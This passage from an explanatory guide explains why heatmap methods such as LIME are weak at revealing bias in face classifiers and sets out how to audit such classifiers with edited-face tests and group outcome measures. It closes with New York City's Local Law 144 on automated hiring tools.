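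Suppose that LIME hides patches with a black fill, which removes both dimples and brightness. For a selected person, the output is 1 whenever the cheeks are visible and 0 whenever they are hidden, so the cheeks get a weight of 1 and every other patch gets 0. For everyone else, the output is always 0 and so are all the weights. (This ignores the small effect of the ridge penalty.)

| | Dimple classifier | Skin-tone classifier |
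|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50% | 70% |
| Selected from group B | 50% | 30% |
| Average cheek weight, all 200 people | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average cheek weight, selected people in group A | 1 | 1 |
| Average cheek weight, selected people in group B | 1 | 1 |
| Average cheek weight, everyone in group A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average cheek weight, everyone in group B | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The averaged heatmaps for all 200 people are identical. If the auditor explains only the selected people, as is common, the maps are identical within each group too. The disparity appears only in separate averages over everyone in each group, and only as a difference in strength. Rescaling each average map to the same maximum, or comparing the maps by correlation, would hide that difference. Counting the selected people in each group is a much simpler way to find the disparity.

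The choice of fill can even make the discriminatory classifier look harmless. LIME's default fill removes the dimples but keeps each patch's average brightness, so the heatmap for the skin-tone classifier would be blank.

### Different maps, same selection rates

Two groups can also have different average heatmaps even when the classifier selects them at the same rate. For example, a classifier might select everyone who wears glasses or smiles. Suppose 40 per cent of people in group A wear glasses in their photographs and nobody smiles, while 40 per cent in group B smile and nobody wears glasses. The classifier selects 40 per cent of each group, but the average map highlights the eye area for group A and the mouth for group B.

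Some researchers would still regard this as a fairness problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, covers methods that compare groups' attributions separately from their outcomes. One measure it discusses is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which values in one distribution would have to move to match another. In the glasses example, the eye weight is 1 for 40 per cent of group A and 0 for everyone else, so the distance between the groups for that weight is 0.4, even though their selection rates are equal.

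One can reasonably argue for measuring this, because an applicant may feel wronged if a company judges other people by their smiles and her by her glasses, even if her group does equally well overall. But in this example the classifier applies one rule to everybody, and the maps differ only because the photographs do, as in the earlier example of smiling women and men.

### Properties without a bright spot

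Heatmaps are poor at showing attributes that are not confined to one region, such as size and colour (*Explaining in Style*, 2021). A classifier may depend heavily on skin tone, age or face shape even when its heatmap looks ordinary.

Suppose a smile can raise a trait classifier's score by 0.3 and light skin can raise it by 0.6. The smile lies within one patch, while the skin covers 60 patches that contribute equally. If LIME hides patches by filling them with black, the mouth patch gets a weight of 0.3 and each skin patch gets 0.01. The heatmap shows a bright mouth on a nearly blank face, although skin tone has twice the effect. Adding up the weights by region would show this, since the skin weights total 0.6.

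With a mid-grey fill, even the regional total can cancel out in the average. If the classifier adds up brightness, a face lighter than the fill gets positive skin weights and a darker face gets negative ones. In a sample with equal numbers of faces at brightness 0.8 and 0.2 and a fill of 0.5, the signed average is zero for every skin patch. Averaging absolute weights would avoid this cancellation. A separate problem is that LIME gives little weight to all-or-nothing features that span many patches, such as the outline of a face.

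Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, found a similar problem in a smile classifier trained on celebrity photographs. On five faces, heatmaps from four gradient-based methods mainly highlighted the mouth, as most people would expect. The researchers then used an image generator to edit the faces. Giving one face darker skin and hair changed an uncertain prediction to a confident "not smiling", and adding moderate make-up to the same face changed it to a confident "smiling". On two of the faces, closing an open mouth barely lowered the classifier's confidence.

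They describe heatmaps as "color-blind" because the maps can respond to colour but do not show how it affects the output. Their evidence is a few hand-edited faces, and the effects varied. Darker skin made no difference on one confidently classified face, and make-up had the opposite effect on another. The edit that darkened the skin also slightly enlarged the eyes. Even so, an auditor who had seen only the heatmaps would have had no reason to test skin tone or make-up.

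In the same study, the heatmaps for an age-estimation model covered most of the image, and the researchers call them mostly inconclusive. A faithful map might look like that if the model used signs of age all over the face. But a map made of noise might look the same, so a diffuse map needs the repeatability checks and negative controls more than a sharp one does.

A model can also be biased even if skin tone has no effect on its output. Muthukumar and colleagues tested a commercial gender classifier that correctly classified 98.5 per cent of lighter-skinned women and 82.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Lightening or darkening the skin in the photographs changed most scores very little, so the gap in accuracy probably came from other features that differ between the groups.

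### The lipstick classifier

Sarridis and colleagues studied a case in which they knew what the classifier had probably learned. They trained a gender classifier on a selection of CelebA photographs in which 99 per cent of the women wore lipstick and 99 per cent of the men did not. They then used FaceX to explain the classifier's predictions on a test set in which lipstick and gender were not linked. FaceX ranked the lips first among its 19 regions.

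The ranking alone would also fit a classifier that used the shape of the lips or the expression of the mouth. The researchers therefore use the 20 lip squares with the highest values to show that the model responds to lipstick. These squares are more informative because the test set is balanced. If the classifier used the shape of women's lips, bare lips should appear among the top squares about as often as painted ones. In ordinary celebrity photographs, painted lips would dominate anyway because so many of the women wear lipstick.

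Patches can still be interpreted in more than one way. Lipstick changes the lips' colour, gloss and contrast with the skin, and the classifier could be using any of these. Sarridis and colleagues also knew which cue they had planted. An auditor who doesn't know the cue could use the patches to form a hypothesis about lipstick, then test it by adding and removing lipstick on the same faces.

Another comparison supports the hypothesis that lipstick also matters in ordinary training data. Without planting any cue, the researchers trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, a dataset designed to be balanced by gender and race. They then explained both models' predictions on the same kind of celebrity photographs. The lips ranked first for the CelebA model and 13th for the FairFace model. Lipstick is closely linked to gender in CelebA, so this is what one would expect if the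 CelebA model had learned to use it, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

FaceX can also detect a property that covers the whole face, if the face has a suitable region. In another experiment, the researchers trained a gender classifier on data in which gender and race matched 99 per cent of the time. The heatmap highlighted the "skin" region, and the patches mostly showed dark skin. The heatmap alone would also have been consistent with a classifier that relied on wrinkles, stubble or make-up.

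Lipstick is an irrelevant cue for a gender classifier, so if a test confirms that the classifier relies on it, the auditor has found one kind of bias. The harm depends on how often the classifier misclassifies women who aren't wearing lipstick, which the heatmap does not show. For an attractiveness classifier, it is harder to tell whether highlighted lips indicate bias. Raters may well prefer faces with lipstick, and if they do, a model that predicts their ratings should use that cue, but an employer who ranked applicants with the model would be rewarding them for wearing make-up.

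### Guessing from a LIME image

Mahadev and Chakravarti (2021), in *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*, show how interpretations arise when researchers inspect LIME images by eye. They examined a general image classifier that came fourth in a competition for models that work well on photographs from around the world. They used its labels "man", "boy", "woman" and "girl" to classify gender in 74 portraits of people of African, Asian and European descent.

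They concluded from the explanations of correct predictions that the classifier was learning "very general female attributes around the eyes and chin". It seemed to them to predict "male" using the cheekbones and the background, where LIME had marked a patch in green on many images. They also thought it was using hair texture, but were not sure how.

The marked patches do not show that the classifier responds to bone structure or hair texture. A patch on the side of the face covers the cheekbone, but also skin, shadow and perhaps the edge of the hair, so labelling it "cheekbones" wrongly suggests that bone structure has been isolated. "Hair texture" has the same problem, because hiding hair also removes its length, colour and outline. The background patch could be a real cue, but LIME's standard display colours a fixed number of top patches even if their weights are tiny, and the study does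 not give the weights. Hiding the background on every portrait and measuring the change in the output would have been a quick test.

The study's clearest evidence of unequal treatment is its error counts. The classifier misclassified 23 of the 41 women and none of the 33 men, and it performed worst on portraits of women of African descent. The researchers did not need LIME to find this disparity, and the LIME images do not explain the errors. To connect the cheekbones to the errors, the researchers would have had to show which property of the cheeks mattered and that it differed between the women the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

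Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women misclassified by the commercial gender classifier they studied had short hair. Hair length was a plausible explanation, so they tested it by training other gender classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. These classifiers were still least accurate for darker-skinned women. This shows that hair is not necessary for the accuracy gap, though it may still have affected the commercial classifier, which the researchers could not retrain.

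### What a heatmap can contribute

Heatmaps are more useful when the highlighted region should not matter. If an expression or trait classifier depends on the background, a hat or a necklace, the auditor can see that something is wrong without knowing exactly which property it uses. MAI-BIAS's *Image explanations*, a report template from a bias-auditing toolkit that uses FaceX, gives over-reliance on accessories as an example of what the maps can reveal. Sarridis and colleagues' FairFace model was trained on data balanced by gender and race, but its map highlighted earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses, which a check of the dataset's balance would have missed.

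LIME's best-known success was showing that a wolf classifier relied on snow in the background. But Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that such successes depend on what the auditor already suspects. They trained X-ray and dog-breed classifiers to rely on a planted cue (a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and tested four gradient-based explanation methods, but not LIME.

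When the tag was in the image and the researchers knew to look for it, the maps usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. The methods could not reliably reveal when a classifier relied on blur. They also gave false positives, since the maps of a classifier that had not learned to use the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map. A conspicuous object can therefore attract attribution whether or not the classifier depends on it, which is a reason for caution when a map highlights earrings or glasses.

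They advise explaining images that contain the suspected cue, and explaining the class associated with it. An auditor who suspects that glasses raise competence scores would include enough people with glasses and explain the "competent" output. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Either way, a highlighted accessory is a good candidate for an edited-face test, and the auditor can compare selection rates to see whether the reliance affects groups differently.

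### How people read explanations of biased models

A heatmap also has to be useful to the people who read it. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare explanations of fair and biased face-recognition models. The fair model was trained on a balanced set of artificial faces, while two biased models were trained on sets that showed either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces only from the front. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the pixels.

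Each person made 32 comparisons. When the biased model had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front, people chose the fair model 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. When the biased model had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, people chose it 58.1 per cent of the time. Their confidence did not reliably follow the models' fairness. The significance tests appear to count individual choices, but choices by the same person are not independent, so the 58.1 per cent is less certain than its p-value of 0.005 suggests. The task was also hard because a lack of side views in the training data does not correspond to any particular region of the face.

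Warning people about a possible problem does not necessarily help them reject a faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heatmap, whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but the only participants who rejected the faulty classifiers were those who had been told about possible cues and saw a different type of explanation, which measures reliance on named concepts.

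*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of user studies, found that heatmaps helped people judge the AI more often than they helped them judge an image. It also found that the design of the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

For explanations with named features, design seems to matter more. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a model that recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The original model approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. Of six kinds of chart, people understood LIME's bar chart best. All the charts used the same underlying values, so the result concerns how LIME presents its weights, not how it calculates them.

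People who understood the biased model better perceived more bias, and those who perceived more bias trusted it less. When the researchers replaced it with a model trained to have similar approval rates across sex and age groups, perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44. Good explanations of named features can therefore move people's judgments in the right direction.

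The judgments also depended on things other than the model's fairness. Showing the same model with a more complex chart lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations. People saw much less bias when they expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them one. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. Readers could react the same way to a table of facial regions, since many associate a row labelled "skin" with race even when the classifier is responding to a blemish or a shadow.

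## Testing for bias with edited faces and group outcomes

When a heatmap highlights a region, an auditor can find out which property of that region matters by changing one property in the photographs and measuring how the score changes. The auditor needs a second kind of test to find out whether the classifier disadvantages a group. This test compares scores, decisions and errors across groups.

### From a bright region to a paired test

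The hypothesis should name a property and a direction, such as "blusher on the cheekbones raises the competence score". The auditor takes photographs of $n$ people without blusher, adds it with editing software and scores both versions. The effect for person $i$, and the test statistic for the average effect, are

$$\delta_i = f(x_i^{\text{edited}}) - f(x_i), \qquad t = \frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta/\sqrt{n}}$$

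where $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that blusher raises the scores of 100 people by 0.15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.03 and $t$ is 5. Comparing 100 people who wear blusher with 100 others who don't would be much less sensitive. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.7, the same difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.10, and $t$ is only 1.5.

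Editing software can also leave traces, such as slight blurring, and the classifier may respond to them. To help rule this out, the auditor makes a control edit, repainting the cheeks in their own colour with the same tool, and subtracts any change in the score from the change measured with blusher. If the control edit raises the score by 0.04, about 0.11 of the increase can be attributed to the blusher. Testing several strengths is also useful, because a classifier that reacts only to very heavy blusher will rarely react to it in practice.

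If half of the women and none of the men wear blusher, an effect of 0.11 adds 0.055 to the women's average score. The effect may also differ between groups, so the auditor should compare $\bar\delta$ across them.

### Eye make-up and a gender classifier

John and colleagues used roughly this method to test their suspicion that their gender classifier relied on make-up. They had expected its map to highlight the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair and bone structure differ between men and women, and not the corners of the eyes. They thought the network had learned the cue from the celebrities in CelebA, who often wear eye make-up.

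The test used a few pictures from the internet of the same people with and without eye make-up, rather than edited photographs. Every man got a lower "male" confidence score with make-up, and every woman got a lower "female" score without it, though the drop was smaller for women. Some predictions flipped, especially for men of East Asian origin. In a published example, the classifier's confidence that a woman was female was 0.98 with eye make-up and 0.06 without it.

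A change of 0.92 is hard to dismiss, and the classifier's 98.37 per cent accuracy on CelebA's own test photographs didn't reveal it. But two photographs of one person can also differ in lighting, expression, hair and other make-up. John and colleagues call the experiment qualitative and don't give the number of pairs or the average change. The experiment makes their explanation more plausible, but editing only the make-up on a larger set of faces would be a much better test.

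### Face shape and a beauty predictor

Fernandes and colleagues tested their beauty predictor on original and edited photographs of 50 women and 50 men, all facing the camera with neutral expressions, from a database not used in training. They made one average face from 30 women and another from 30 men. They then made two copies of each photograph, shifting the face shape 50 per cent towards the female average in one and the male average in the other. They also made a symmetrical copy of each version, including the original, by joining one half of the face to its mirror image. This gave six versions of each face, or 600 images.

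Six scores for one face are not independent, so the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each face its own baseline:

$$y_{ik} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot z_{ik} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is the score of version $k$ of face $i$, $z_{ik}$ records the person's sex and the edits, and $u_i$ is the baseline. With only two versions per face, this amounts to analysing the paired differences.

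The predictor scored feminised faces slightly above masculinised ones for both women and men, with and without the symmetry edit. On its scale from 0 to 1, the confidence intervals for the difference run from about 0.01 to 0.03, equivalent to roughly a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale. The predictor's average error against human ratings is larger, at 0.08. The standardised effects of 0.88 to 1.27 would usually count as large, because they are measured relative to the small variation that remains once each face has its own baseline.

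The symmetry results are less clear. Symmetrical versions scored significantly higher only for women's faces that had also been feminised or masculinised. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that symmetry helped only women, but they do not report a direct test of whether its effect differed between women and men. A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men do not establish that difference. The paper's abstract also describes an interaction between sex and the feminising edit, but the test of that interaction gave a p-value of 0.066.

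A heatmap could not have revealed the preference for feminine shapes. LIME compares a visible jaw with a hidden one, not with a jaw of another shape, so a highlighted jaw would fit a preference for either narrow or wide jaws. The edit also moved features all over the face, so its effect has no single location. Symmetry is even harder to locate because it is a relation between the two halves of the face.

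The test doesn't show where the preference came from. About 80 per cent of the training photographs were from SCUT-FBP5500, whose raters were young and Asian, and the psychological studies that the researchers review have conflicting results on whether people prefer masculine or feminine faces in men. Asking people to rate the edited faces would show whether the preference came from the raters or arose in the predictor itself.

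### What else an edit changes

Most edits to a face change more than one property. Feminising a face, for example, may also make it look younger. The auditor can check for such side effects by asking people to rate both versions for the intended property and for others, such as age, health and expression. If raters also judge the feminised face to be five years younger, the test cannot separate the effect of femininity from that of youth.

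A beauty filter changes many properties at once, which is acceptable if the hypothesis is about attractiveness as a whole. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) used a filter to test seven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on photographs of 462 people with and without the filter. Human raters found 96.1 per cent of the faces more attractive after filtering and none less attractive. For each photograph, the models chose between two answers in 91 scenarios, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. The researchers ran about 7 million prompts in total, varying the order of the options and repeating each question with three random seeds.

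On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers in 83.8 per cent of the scenarios, and in 92.6 per cent of the 33 that paired a positive trait with a negative one. These figures come from the results table; the abstract gives 86.2 and 94.8 per cent. When the answers to those 33 changed, they almost always moved towards the positive trait. These models therefore reproduced the human tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities.

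These percentages count significant effects but give little information about their size, because with 462 faces per version, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The test also treated the filtered and original photographs as separate groups rather than as pairs, which probably made it less sensitive. All seven models were open and had 4 to 13 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The researchers left out GPT-4 partly because the terms of their face databases forbid sending the photographs to such services.

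An auditor could generate faces with the desired property instead of editing existing ones, but image generators add stereotypes of their own. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) prompted two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for happy and unhappy people, among others. The newer version's "unhappy" faces looked older and less groomed as well as sad, and the women wore no make-up. A classifier that scored these faces lower could be responding to any of these differences.

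### Measuring outcomes by group

Suppose that a company scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B for apparent competence, and interviews everyone above a cut-off. The simplest measure of group disparity is the score gap, the difference between the average scores:

$$\text{gap} = \bar s_A - \bar s_B$$

If the averages are 3.4 and 3.1, the gap is 0.3 points. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.6, dividing the gap by it gives 0.5, which the auditor can compare with gaps on other scales.

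A score gap affects people through decisions, and its effect depends on the cut-off. The selection-rate ratio compares the share of each group that gets through:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{k_B / n_B}{k_A / n_A}$$

where $k$ is the number selected and $n$ the number of applicants. If the company interviews 40 people from group A and 28 from group B, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. A common American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.80 as a warning sign. With so few applicants, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.04, so chance could explain the difference.

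The third measure compares errors, which requires a correct answer for each person. If the human ratings serve as the correct answers, the false rejection rate in group $g$ is

$$\text{FRR}_g = \frac{\text{people in } g \text{ rated above the cut-off but rejected}}{\text{all people in } g \text{ rated above the cut-off}}$$

If raters put 40 people from group A and 30 from group B above the cut-off, and the classifier rejects 8 from group A and 9 from group B, the false rejection rates are 20 and 30 per cent. The auditor should also report false selections, because moving the cut-off lowers one kind of error and raises the other.

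### Equal errors against biased ratings

Error rates have a serious weakness when the "correct" answers are trait impressions. Suppose the two groups would get the same average rating from unprejudiced raters, but the actual raters score everyone in group B lower by $b$:

$$y_i = q_i \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad y_i = q_i - b \ \text{ in group B}$$

where $q_i$ is the rating without prejudice. A classifier that predicts every $y_i$ exactly has no errors in either group, and so passes any test of equal errors. It also reproduces the whole gap. With $b = 0.3$, a developer could remove the gap by adding 0.3 to every score in group B. The average error against the ratings would then rise from 0 to 0.3 in that group, so an auditor who looked only at errors would prefer the biased version.

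Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people only measures their prejudice more precisely. Ratings from a more varied panel might shrink $b$, but an employer who claims that the scores identify competent workers still needs to compare the scores with a measure of job performance. That measure can be biased too. For a trait classifier trained on ratings, equal error rates show only that its predictions match the raters' judgments equally well for both groups.

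### An outcome audit of three gender classifiers

Errors are easier to interpret for gender classifiers, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Doh and colleagues tested three widely used ones, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on 26,400 generated faces. Each of the two Stable Diffusion versions had produced 200 faces for every combination of two genders, three racial categories and eleven prompts. Ten of the prompts included a word such as "happy" or "unintelligent", and one had no such word. For gender and race group $g$ and word $a$, the accuracy is

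$$\text{accuracy}_{g,a} = \frac{100}{N_{g,a}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{g,a}} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

where $N_{g,a}$ is the number of faces, $\hat y_i$ the predicted gender and $y_i$ the gender in the prompt. If a classifier gets 150 of 200 faces right, its accuracy is 75 per cent.

On women's faces from the older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained a negative word:

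| Classifier | "Happy" | "Unhappy" | "Intelligent" | "Unintelligent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 84.8% | 28.5% | 76.2% | 32.8% |
| DeepFace | 68.7% | 11.3% | 64.0% | 18.5% |

FairFace did much better, with an accuracy of at least 91.3 per cent for every word. On men's faces, DeepFace never fell below 98.5 per cent and InsightFace never fell below 72.5 per cent. The worst result was for "unhappy" Black women from the newer generator, where InsightFace was right on about 2 of 200 faces (1 per cent).

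The overall pattern is clear, but one baseline is unreliable. The paper reports an average InsightFace accuracy of 80.9 per cent for women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a trait word, but its separate figures for Asian, Black and White women average only 62.2 per cent.

The audit doesn't establish why the errors occurred, because each word produced a different set of faces rather than edited versions of the same faces. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, an earlier study of the older generator, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) observed that the women generated with negative words tended to look older, with neutral or downturned mouths and often no make-up. They suggest that the classifiers lack an important cue when make-up is missing, which would fit John and colleagues' result. Adding make-up to the "unhappy" women and classifying them again would test this directly.

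The formula also counts a prediction as wrong if the generator produced a man when the prompt specified a woman. This probably explains only a small part of the errors, since FairFace classified more than nine in ten of the older generator's "unhappy" women as female. Measuring how often the classifiers fail on real women would still require photographs of people who have stated their gender.

### What New York City requires of hiring tools

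New York City's Local Law 144 requires some outcome measures. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the city's Public Advocate, describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. Employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law covers tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions. The law would cover a competence score computed from applicants' faces if an employer used it in one of these ways.

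For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate the selection rate of each group and divide it by the highest group's rate:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{rate}_g}{\max_h \text{rate}_h}$$

For a tool that gives scores, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. The auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data from the impact ratios, but must justify this and still report their numbers and rates.

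One of the rule's worked examples concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3 per cent score above the median, compared with 44.7 per cent of 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, but only 3 of the 12 score above the median, and one more doing so would raise their ratio to 0.44. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals, though an auditor would do well to add them.

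Using the median can also hide a disparity among the highest scores. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are from one group and 4 from the other, the selection-rate ratio is 0.25. An auditor should therefore also calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

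The rule sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require error rates or explanations such as heatmaps. The calculations leave out age, disability and attractiveness, so a tool that favoured good-looking people equally within every sex and racial group could have perfect impact ratios.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. The State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law was still in effect in late 2026. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from a department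 with a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.
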